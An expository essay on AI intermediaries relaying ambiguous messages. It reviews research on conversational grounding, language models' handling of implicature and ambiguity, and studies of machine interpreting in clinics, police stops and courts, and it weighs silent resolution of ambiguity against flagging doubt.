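It matters what each party thinks the other knows. In the factory calculation, the manager chose words with the customer's suspicions in mind. If the manager wrongly assumes that the customer has no opinion, a manager whose whole batch failed writes "some" one third of the time, as in the first case, and a suspicious customer who knows this should end up at 0.43 instead of 0.36.

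Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. If both people know that a part is faulty, that fact is common ground only if each also believes the knowledge is shared. Clark and Bangerter distinguish communal common ground, which two people have because they belong to the same profession or city, from personal common ground, which comes from what they have said and seen together.

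People add to their common ground through a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding. One person says something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, often just a reply that fits. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". They both have good reason to think she understood the question only after this exchange. People try to understand each other well enough for their current purposes, not perfectly.

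When an AI intermediary resolves an ambiguity without telling either party, a reply that seems to fit can be misleading. If the AI turns the supplier's "next Friday" into the wrong date, the buyer may still answer, "Great, we'll be ready", and the supplier will take this as acceptance of the right date. Both parties then have the kind of evidence people normally rely on to confirm they understood each other, but they expect the goods a week apart.

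A recipient who has the original words and the right background may still not use that background at once. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (Barr et al., 2025) describes a continuing dispute about this. Some early experiments suggested that listeners start from their own point of view and then correct themselves using common ground, but later studies cast doubt on this.

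### Is an intermediary an overhearer or an addressee?

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much it matters whether a listener can take part in a conversation. One person described a set of picture cards so that a partner could pick out the matching ones, and the pair repeated the task over several rounds. Overhearers heard every word and tried to match the cards too, but couldn't speak. According to the summary in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the partners were nearly perfect, while the overhearers got about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. People who began listening only in the third round did worst, at 68 to 73 percent, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

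This fits Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, in which a pair keep talking until the partner has understood and then move on, even if others are still puzzled. Pairs also develop shorthand. In an older experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "the martini" after a few rounds, which is much harder to follow for someone who missed the start.

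Outsiders can often work out what the players meant, however. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed 60 people written exchanges from other people's matching games, in random order, and asked them to choose the right picture out of twelve. They were right 62 percent of the time, against 8.3 percent for guessing, because the players' nicknames usually kept some resemblance to the picture.

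An intermediary is partly an addressee and partly an overhearer. The speaker chooses words that fit what the recipient knows, which the intermediary may not know. If the supplier writes "same arrangement as at Easter", the buyer remembers the arrangement, but an AI that joined the correspondence in October does not, much like an overhearer who came in at round three. Unlike an overhearer, the intermediary can often ask the speaker a question, and the speaker then has to make sure that it understands too. A hospital interpreter who is free to ask questions is much closer to an addressee than an AI that turns stored complaints into notes overnight.

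When the overhearers in these experiments misunderstood, they hurt only their own scores, but an intermediary passes its misunderstanding on to the recipient, who might have understood the original. So when a message seems to rest on the two parties' shared history, it is safer to relay "same arrangement as at Easter" than a best guess such as "delivery to the rear entrance". This argument is weaker when the parties are strangers. A complaints clerk, for example, knows no more about the customer than the AI does, and may know less if the AI has read the whole exchange and the clerk sees only the AI's note.

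An AI could in theory make up for a late start by reading the entire history, but this didn't work very well when Wang and colleagues tested it in 2025. They gave the overhearer's task to seven models that accept text and images, all now old, using transcripts from ten pairs of people who had matched every card correctly. The best average accuracy in any round was 76.5 percent, and the models didn't reliably improve as they read more of a pair's conversation. Some of these failures may have come from poor vision instead of poor understanding, since the models did better with fewer pictures to choose from.

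### How well language models recognise implicatures

Early results depended heavily on a model's size. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models' interpretations with people's. GPT-4o's were close to people's on all three types of implicature tested, while smaller models were less consistent.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They collected 271 utterances that each implied a belief, had linguists check them, and asked 90 people to rate how likely each belief was. The models then had to say whether each belief was true or false.

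| Kind of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all", from phone calls | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper articles | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Two-line exchanges from existing test sets | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Remarks in real phone conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The two-line exchanges include something close to an indirect request. One person asks, "Do you need help with anything?" and the other answers that a friend was looking for someone to buy drinks. The listener should conclude that buying the drinks would help. The score of 0.81 covers all 144 two-line exchanges, so it is only a rough guide to how well models handle requests.

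The real phone conversations are closest to what an intermediary has to relay, and on these, every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance. Since the implied belief was always the right answer, the models must often have rejected inferences that people accepted. People's answers counted as correct if their average rating was above the raters' usual level, while a model's answer counted as correct if it assigned "true" a higher probability than "false". This difference could explain part of the gap between people and models, but probably not the below-chance scores.

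The perfect scores on "some" are weak evidence that the models inferred what the speaker meant. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues repeated the test without showing the models the utterance or its context, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "not all" item right. They may have relied on how plausible statements like "Not all places nail them for tax" are on their own. An intermediary that did the same would add "not all" even when the manager had tested only three units.

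Models also had trouble when a later remark affected what a speaker seemed to imply. In one phone call, a speaker mentions living close to the golf course, which suggests that they play there, and then adds that the house is taking up time. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 left its inference unchanged 96 percent of the time when the next remark was irrelevant. When the next remark should have strengthened or weakened the implied belief, the model responded correctly only 32 percent of the time. This is worrying for an AI that relays a long exchange, because speakers often qualify what they said a few messages earlier.

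### More thinking can make a model more literal

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Kou and colleagues tested whether the amount of reasoning changes how models understand everyday sentences. For each model, they varied only that amount and asked questions such as whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play.

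Full-length thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or", or both more literally. Qwen3-32B took "some" to mean "not all" 51 percentage points less often with thinking on, and GPT-5 did so 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Four models moved the other way, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read "some" less literally with thinking on.

Kou and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 36 percent of the time with no reasoning, 52 percent after 128 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), and 1 percent after its full reasoning. Its reasoning seems to have started with the everyday meaning and then rejected it by checking what "some" strictly entails.

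Thinking helped with figurative language and with implicatures that depend on context. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. So a developer who turned thinking off to fix the problem would also make the intermediary worse at understanding replies like "I wore gloves."

Both readings of "some" are valid, but they could lead to different paraphrases. An AI at low effort might paraphrase "Some of the units failed" as "part of the batch failed", while at high effort it might write "at least one unit failed". The message the customer gets would then depend on a setting that neither party knows about. If the manager and the customer each had their own AI, with different settings, the two systems could also read the same sentence differently.

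The results also depend on how the researchers ask the question. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read "some" 21 points less literally when the answers were yes or no, but 5 points more literally when it had three options. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether models understand implicatures or only appear to under certain test conditions, and compares models' answers to questions with the probabilities that the models assign directly.

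These tests don't show whether models can adjust to a speaker's directness. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took their human ratings from native English speakers with a degree living in Canada, the United States or Britain. Kou and colleagues' main results are also for English, although they found the same shift towards literal readings in a smaller set machine-translated into German and Chinese. A model could match these standards and still misread a Japanese supplier's polite refusal as an invitation to bargain.

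### Noticing that there is a second reading

Choosing the most likely reading of a phrase is a different skill from noticing its other possible readings. An AI that always takes "next Friday" as the later date may be right most of the time, but it will never warn a buyer that the phrase could also mean the earlier one.

People can infer what a speaker meant or ask, and they switch between the two quickly. Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which a student showed passers-by a photograph of four kinds of flower and asked about the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55 percent of people described it, and the rest asked which one the student meant. When none stood out, only 15 percent picked one.

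In a second version, the photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then president, beside his much less famous budget director, David Stockman. The wording of the question changed how sure people felt. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 percent answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man. When the student asked whether they had "any idea at all" who the man was, nobody said "Reagan", 20 percent said "Stockman", and the rest asked which man.

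In the rational speech acts model, the pragmatic listener calculates a probability for every state, so the same calculation can identify the most probable state and show how close the others are. The customer who reaches 0.36 for "not all" has "all failed" as a best guess but good reason to doubt it. Language models often give only the guess, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes.

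Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, try to recover the missing probabilities. They first ask a model to write out different clarifications of a question. For "When did the series The Office end?", these might specify the American version or the British one. The model then groups clarifications that mean the same thing and, in one variant, estimates how likely each group is. The uncertainty is the entropy of the result:

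$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of reading $k$. If "next Friday" is equally likely to mean either date, $H$ is 1. If one date has a probability of 0.95, $H$ is about 0.29, and the intermediary has much less reason to hesitate.

Earlier methods had the model answer each clarified question, then compared the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that this can hide an ambiguity. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the difference could matter later in the conversation. Comparing the readings directly also suits an intermediary better, because it relays messages and may have no answers to compare.

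The results are better than chance, but not by much. Nahum and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen ambiguous question above a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing would score 50. Averaged over three benchmarks, their best method scored 63.3, against 60.9 for the best earlier method they tested. Asking the model directly whether a question was ambiguous generally worked less well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of trivia questions, for example, it scored 66.7 and the new method 71.5.

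These scores are hard to apply to relaying because the benchmarks contain questions put to an AI, including some about pictures and databases, rather than messages meant for someone else. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the method used only about 157 output tokens per trivia question, so an intermediary could list the possible readings of every message that contains a date, price or quantity.

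The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may make it worse at handling ambiguity. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on Chinese sentences with 18 kinds of ambiguous structure. Models without this training sometimes kept several meanings open, but after it they became overconfident and tended towards the dominant reading. That may suit someone who wants a quick answer, but it is riskier when the model is relaying another person's words.

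A model that recognises an ambiguity in a test may miss it elsewhere. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found signs that models partly resolve ambiguity from memory. A system could recognise the classroom sentence about the telescope and overlook the same structure in "We'll replace the unit with the damaged cable." *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) treats spotting an ambiguous sentence and stating its meanings as separate tasks. An intermediary needs to do both, because a warning that the sentence is unclear doesn't tell the customer that the company may be offering to replace either a unit or a cable.

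Finally, no method can list a reading that the model doesn't know. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book* that is ambiguous only to someone who knows there is more than one film. In the paper's tests, larger models recognised more of the possible readings. In trade, "ten tons" can mean metric tons or American short tons, which are about 9 percent lighter. If the speaker means short tons, an AI that knows only the metric ton will find one reading, calculate an uncertainty of zero, and relay the wrong weight.

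## What machine interpreting gets wrong

Machine interpreting is live speech translation. In a clinic, the system has to recognize words despite background noise and false starts, choose the right reading of each sentence, translate it and say it aloud while the patient waits. Most research on machine interpreting errors comes from medicine, where a wrong word can change a treatment and trained interpreters provide a standard of comparison.

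### Google Translate against trained interpreters

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested the app on 14 passages of doctors speaking to patients, taken from recordings of outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and included every "ah" and "um". An investigator read each passage aloud into an iPhone, once for each of six languages. For each language, an interpreter listened to the original recordings and interpreted the same passages.

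Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated all the results back into English. Two researchers compared these versions with what the doctors had said. A clinician with 25 years of experience judged which discrepancies could matter to a patient's care, without knowing which came from the app.

The clinician found significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 passages (33.3 percent) and in 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8 percent).

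| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error, out of 14 | Interpreter: the same, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Some errors reversed an instruction. A doctor's "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." An explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, came back as something about "self-prevention". The clinician accepted "swelling" for "cyst" because a cyst usually looks like a swelling.

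Smaller errors of wording are harder to count. The paper lists 28 linguistically wrong passages for the app and 17 for the interpreters. But the clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong, and for Burmese the paper lists eight clinically wrong passages and only four linguistically wrong ones. The linguistic count therefore probably leaves out the clinically wrong passages. If so, the app made an error of either kind in 56 of its 84 passages and the interpreters in 21 of theirs. These totals would also fit the paper's remark that nearly half of all the incorrect translations mattered clinically, since 32 of 77 did.

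The sample is small. The same 14 passages appear in all six languages, so one awkward passage could produce six errors, and the 84 results are not independent. The abstract and the results section give different test statistics, though the clinical difference is highly significant in both. The app was probably much worse than these interpreters, but the share of passages it gets wrong in another clinic could differ from a third.

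The app and the interpreters also received different recordings. An investigator reading from a transcript may speak more clearly than a busy doctor, which would help the app. But a doctor's pauses and emphasis show where one thought ends and the next begins, and someone reading aloud can easily lose them. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Finally, the speech went one way, so nobody could ask a question. This made no difference to the app, which doesn't ask questions anyway, but it kept the interpreters from asking them, as they are supposed to under medical interpreters' codes. In one passage, a doctor tells a diabetic patient that if their blood sugar falls below 80, they "may want to get something to combat your blood sugar". The doctor means something to raise it, but a patient who has spent years trying to lower their blood sugar could easily hear the opposite. In a real visit,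 an interpreter could have checked, so the 4.8 percent may overstate how often these interpreters would leave a patient with the wrong idea.

### How often human interpreters go wrong

The 4.8 percent figure is based on very few interpreters. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinical errors and nine of the 17 smaller ones. All the interpreters had completed a recognised four-week course, but none held national certification. Feinberg and colleagues warn against generalising from them to other interpreters of the same languages.

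In *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores and colleagues (2012) analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18 percent could have clinical consequences. This was true of 12 percent of professional interpreters' errors and 22 percent of those made by relatives, untrained staff and other stand-ins. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, it was 2 percent.

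These percentages are shares of errors, while Feinberg and colleagues' are shares of passages, so the 12 percent and the 4.8 percent are not comparable. The older study still shows that "human interpreter" is too broad a category to serve as a baseline, because an app could do better than a patient's cousin and much worse than a well-trained professional.

People also seem to reach an understanding despite many small errors. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, a review, describes a randomised trial by Crossman and colleagues that compared telephone interpreters, in-person interpreters and doctors who spoke the family's language. Agreement between patients and providers was high in all three groups and did not differ significantly. Part of the reason may be that doctors ask again when they get an odd answer, so an error that a researcher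 would count on the recording does no harm.

### A purpose-built system on scripted visits

Results for a system designed for hospitals look much better. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that the researchers' own institution, UTHealth Houston, had developed. Native speakers acted out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 33 lines of dialogue in English and Spanish. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters translated every line, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the recorded translations from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the app.

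The study tested whether the app was "non-inferior" to the interpreters, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 0.30 points. The app passed on a given quality if the whole confidence interval for the interpreters' lead was below 0.30.

| Quality | Interpreters' average lead | Upper end of the interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology accuracy | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
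| Adequacy of meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

Some raters probably recognized the app by its synthetic voice, which may have lowered its scores, especially for fluency. But the result for meaning depends on the margin. When Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a margin of 0.20 on the first two visits, only terminology passed. An average can also hide a rare but serious error. If the app had got one of the 33 lines completely wrong, scoring 1 where the interpreters scored 5, and had matched them on every other line, its average would have been only 0.12 below theirs.

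The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Spanish was also one of Google Translate's two best languages, with significant errors in 2 of 14 passages. The remaining difference could come from the newer system, the easier material or both.

The material was easier partly because scripts tend to leave out ambiguity. Scriptwriters know what each line should convey and usually make it clear. For example, the scripted doctor asks, "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?", which names the drug and the treatment. In an ordinary visit, the doctor might ask, "Still doing the rinses?" when the patient has two kinds of rinse at home.

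An actor also reads the next scripted line however the machine translated the last one, so the answer about rinses is always correct. A real patient who misunderstood the question might give an answer that made no sense, or one that made sense but was wrong. The raters also knew the scenario, so they could tell what each line was supposed to mean, which a patient listening to the translation often can't.

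The raters didn't agree very well. Their overall Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Singh and colleagues attribute this mainly to clinicians having different standards and no joint training in scoring. The scale may also have contributed, because most scores were 5, and when scores hardly vary, a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha.

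Clinicians rating an ambiguous line might also disagree because they understood the original differently, so a translation that seems perfect to one seems wrong to another. Nobody recorded how each rater understood the line, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a rater was strict or had a different reading in mind.

The averages still have some value despite the low agreement among raters. The fluency gap is more than a point, which is too large for low agreement to explain. But the finding on meaning depends on a much smaller difference, and raters who overlook errors make any two interpreters look alike. This is a particular problem in a study designed to show that one interpreter is not much worse than the other.

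### Earphones, glasses and a language model

Consumer devices now offer live translation as well. *Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology* (Anisman, Pudik and colleagues, 2026) tested Apple's AirPods and Meta's AI glasses in three mock visits about nose and sinus problems. In Spanish, the AirPods made two clinically significant errors in 116 sentences and the glasses made seven. In Mandarin, which the glasses didn't support, the AirPods made nine in 91 sentences. The study timed an in-person interpreter for comparison but did not score the interpreter's accuracy.

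These rates of roughly 2 to 10 percent are lower than Google Translate's 33.3 percent, but they are per sentence, so a system has several chances to make an error in a 78-word passage. The actors also worked from scripts, in what Anisman and colleagues describe as ideal conditions.

The devices in the study handled most medical terms well, including "endoscopy" and "nasal polyps", but one turned "liver disease" into "liberty disease". In Mandarin, "blowing your nose" became "blowing with wind". One device failed to detect the word "not" and reversed an instruction.

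A doctor who hears "liberty disease" will know at once that something is wrong, but a patient who hears an instruction without its "not" has no reason to doubt it. The output sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, which Lopez Vera (2026) calls the "confidence illusion" in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*. In her hypothetical example, a patient uses an idiom for chest pressure, the machine translates it as "discomfort", and the doctor puts off further tests.

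Choosing the wrong reading of an ambiguous message usually produces an error that is hard to notice, because both readings make sense. An error count therefore understates the danger if it gives a plausible wrong date the same weight as an obvious error like "liberty disease".

Context seems to help a great deal. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, recorded 20 real heart and lung consultations in Taiwan and kept the unfinished sentences and ambiguous phrasing. Eight medical interpreters rated a selection of the translations from 0 to 5. The median rating was 5 for ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app built largely on Google's technology.

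GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions explained who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was. It also worked from typed transcripts, so it couldn't mishear anything. The researchers chose 40 of 2,450 exchanges after dropping those that all three systems translated identically, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a whole visit. Even so, a general language model that is now old did far better than the kind of system many clinics use. Feinberg and colleagues' 33.3 percent is a good reason to be wary of a popular free app, but it is a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

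### How an error gets into the record

An interpreter's mistake can outlast the conversation. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how these scribes handle interpreters' errors. Three medical students acted out five scripted visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and two commercial scribes wrote notes from the recordings.

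One scribe's notes contained 11 of the 20 errors and the other's contained 12. When a patient said the problem had begun three months ago and the interpreter said "more than three months ago", both notes recorded the longer period. In another visit, the doctor asked about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools. Without borderline cases like this one, the totals would be 9 and 11.

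The scribes could hear both the patient's Spanish and the interpreter's English, so they often had two conflicting versions of the same statement, and in effect they chose one without flagging the conflict. When the interpreter made an error relaying the patient's words, one scribe repeated it 8 times out of 10 and the other did so every time. When the error was in relaying the doctor's words, which were already in English, the first scribe repeated it only three times and the second only twice. The language of the original probably matters, but it can't fully explain the difference, because one scribe recovered "wheezing" from the Spanish after the interpreter had left it out.

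A correct note can also hide an interpreting mistake. In one scene, the doctor prescribed two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes said six, so Rabotin and colleagues rightly didn't count this as an error carried into the record. But the patient would go home planning to take 50% more than the doctor intended, and anyone who checked the note later would find nothing wrong with it.

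The researchers planted these errors, so the results measure how far an error travels, not how often interpreters make one. None of the errors came from an ambiguous message, but an interpreter's guess about one would look just like the planted substitutions and additions. If an interpreter hears "next Friday" and says "Friday the 11th", a scribe has even less reason to object, because the two versions don't contradict each other.

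### Emergency departments

*Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review covering English-speaking countries, found that fewer than a third of emergency patients who prefer another language receive professional interpreting. For the rest, the alternative to a machine may be a relative, a few shared words or nothing. *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, a study set in Geneva's university hospitals, mentions anecdotal evidence that staff there widely use translation apps when interpreters are unavailable or impractical, although the hospitals have offered interpreters since 1999.

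Dublin's St James's Hospital, the largest acute hospital in Ireland, has looked for translation technology. According to Echo Live's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, the hospital wanted a tool for when staff urgently need to make themselves understood, and for short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. The tool had to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context and comply with data protection law. It could meet all three requirements without ever telling a doctor that it had to guess when translating "my grandmother".

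*Lost in translation*, a column in *The Irish Times* (Emerson, December 2026), called AI translation in healthcare a good news story and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This is partly right, since emergency departments are noisy and rushed. But they also offer help that other settings lack, because a patient can point to where it hurts and a doctor can examine the place. When a supplier says "next Friday", there is nothing to point to, and the buyer may not discover a mistranslation for a week.

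Whether machine interpreting works depends on how success is measured. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations through a voice translation app in which health professionals said they had achieved their goal more than 80 percent of the time but were satisfied with the quality of communication only 54 percent of the time. Neither figure measures translation errors, and a doctor who receives a fluent but mistranslated answer may well report both success and satisfaction.

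Researchers in emergency care have often tested machine translation on written instructions rather than conversation. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) and *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) both concern instructions that patients take home to read. In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) point out that research on AI translation in healthcare generally also focuses on written text, and that evidence on live speech is sparse.

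Results for written translation don't carry over easily to speech. Kokorelias and colleagues describe a study of discharge instructions in which more than 90 percent of sentences were translated accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, accuracy was about 89 percent for GPT-4 and about 80 percent for Google Translate, a drop they attribute to clinicians' long, complicated sentences. A nurse can correct written instructions before handing them over, but a patient hears a spoken translation before anyone can correct it.

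Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* announces an upcoming live trial at a large Australian hospital network. The network will keep professional interpreters for complex care and sensitive conversations.

### Three cases from the police and the courts

In 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The app produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means something closer to "Can I find the car?" The trooper found drugs, but in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) a federal court threw out the evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood the request and freely agreed.

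This was a plain mistranslation. The English verb "search" can mean looking through something or looking for something, and Spanish normally uses different verbs for the two, so the app had to choose. But no English speaker would have doubted that a trooper standing beside a car was asking to look through it.

Also in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, *Haaretz* and *The Guardian* reported. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning", which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. This was a mistranslation too, since the caption was not a threat on any reading. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, so the police relied on a translation that looked clear. They released him after a few hours.

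*State v. Demesme*, a 2017 Louisiana case, involved ambiguity but no translation. A suspect told the police that if they thought he was guilty, they should "just give me a lawyer dog". The state's supreme court declined to hear his appeal, and one justice wrote that his "ambiguous and equivocal" mention of a "lawyer dog" was not a request for a lawyer. The suspect was almost certainly using "dog" to address the officer, like "man", and a comma in the transcript would have made that clear. Turning speech into text can create an ambiguity that the people in the room never heard.

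### How many errors come from ambiguity

The studies describe eight errors in enough detail to classify by cause. Three are from Feinberg and colleagues, who don't say whether the app or an interpreter was responsible, and five are from Anisman and colleagues. The Kansas and Facebook cases bring the total to ten.

| Cause | Errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "liver" as "liberty"; "flow" as "throat"; "not" missed altogether | 3 |
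| Figurative or idiomatic phrase taken literally | "your eyes may water" as more water flowing from the eye; "blowing your nose" as "blowing with wind" | 2 |
| Plain mistranslation | "cyst" as "swelling"; "even if" lost from an instruction; the body attacking itself as "self-prevention"; "search" as "find"; "good morning" as "attack them" | 5 |
| Ambiguity that could have misled a careful listener | none | 0 |

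Several of these words, including "water", "blow" and "search", have more than one dictionary meaning, but the speakers could plausibly have meant only one. A better system could have avoided all ten errors without asking anyone what they meant.

Ambiguity may cause errors that the published examples don't show, because researchers choose examples that readers will recognise as mistakes, and a plausible wrong reading is hard to recognise. The cause of most of the errors they counted is unknown. Feinberg and colleagues found 32 clinically significant errors and Anisman and colleagues found 18, but neither paper breaks them down by cause.

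None of the five studies of spoken visits recorded how often an error began with an ambiguous message. Feinberg and colleagues sorted errors by severity, while Singh and colleagues and Anisman and colleagues both scored the quality of each line or sentence. Rabotin and colleagues planted omissions, substitutions and additions. Chao and colleagues came closest because they deliberately kept ambiguous phrasing, but their research team decided what each speaker had meant before the interpreters gave their scores. This method would have given full marks to a lucky guess and could have marked down a translation as unclear for keeping both readings open.

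Translating the results back into English can also hide a guess. Suppose a patient says "My grandmother had breast cancer" about their mother's mother, and an app translates "grandmother" into Mandarin as *nainai*, the father's mother. A translator who has never seen the original may reasonably translate the Mandarin back as "My grandmother had breast cancer." The researchers would find a perfect match, even though the Mandarin sentence refers to the wrong grandmother.

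Back-translation can also make a good interpretation look wrong. If the target language uses one word for both cysts and swellings, the interpreter may have been right to use it, and the back-translator may have picked the wrong English word. The "cyst" example could therefore be a measurement error.

Miao and colleagues' translated notes show that unsupported choices are common when researchers look for them directly, though many of those choices would have done no harm. None of the studies of spoken visits includes an equivalent count. Better microphones and models should make errors like "liberty disease" rarer, but they won't help determine which grandmother a patient meant if the patient never said.

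## Resolving silently and flagging the doubt

An interpreter who picks the likelier reading and carries on is doing what ordinary listeners do all day. The argument for letting an AI do the same has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Context settles most ambiguities.
2. Listeners settle them without noticing, and conversation works well anyway.
3. Interruptions and warnings cost time and make people trust the intermediary less.
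4. So the intermediary should choose the likeliest reading and relay it without comment.

The first premise is true of most sentences. Readers don't need a note explaining that "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" isn't about one person. But *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) pointed out that context often can't supply a gender, tense or number that the target language requires. For gender at least, this problem is not rare. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to ambiguous gender given how often it appears in real text.

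The second premise describes people who are talking to each other and can correct a wrong guess a turn or two later. A recipient who gets only the intermediary's guess can't correct it, even if they could have chosen better themselves. If the supplier's lorries come every second Friday, the buyer probably knows which Friday is next, and the AI probably doesn't.

The third premise is partly true. An interpreter who stops a speech takes time from everyone in the room, but a note under a written message takes a few seconds to read. Warnings may well make people trust an intermediary less, which is a loss only if the trust was deserved.

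Even if all three premises held, the argument would leave out what happens when the guess is wrong. Neither the buyer nor the supplier can tell from a fluent message that the intermediary guessed, so neither can start to correct the mistake.

### How well people notice a bad translation

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how much people notice translation errors in a study of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained errors. In each message a fictional Spanish speaker described a place in the museum, and the visitor chose which of two pictures showed it. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed characters on the floor, and the wrong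 one showed sticky notes that visitors had written.

Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't notice any of the types of error, including clumsy English such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Both they and visitors who knew some Spanish chose the right picture less often when a translation was misleading. The type of error didn't significantly affect people's confidence. Xiao and colleagues concluded that many people relied on the translations because they had no way to check them and didn't know what else to do.

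The errors in the museum were mistranslations. A plausible wrong reading should be even harder to notice.

At the end of the study, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 2.81 among those who had seen clumsy but harmless wording and 2.90 among those who had seen misleading translations, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had told visitors after each answer whether it was right, so the second group knew when they had chosen wrongly. People seem to judge a translator by how it sounds about as much as by whether it misleads them, so a system that always sounds sure can keep their trust even when its translations are misleading.

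The AI should still resolve an ambiguity silently when only one reading is plausible, or when the recipient would do the same thing under either reading. If someone writes in a holiday message that they saw a man with a telescope, the AI should translate it without mentioning the ambiguity.

### How translation systems choose a gender

Gender is the best-studied case of silent resolution. Translating "the housekeeper" into Italian requires picking a masculine or feminine form, and researchers can count which one a system picks. They often use WinoMT, a 2019 set of English test sentences about people in various occupations. In "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", the pronoun shows that the mechanic is a woman. Replacing "she" with "they" leaves the mechanic's gender open.

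*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) recounts studies which found that translation systems relied on stereotypes even when the context contradicted them. For example, a system might translate "mechanic" as masculine even when the source text calls the mechanic "she".

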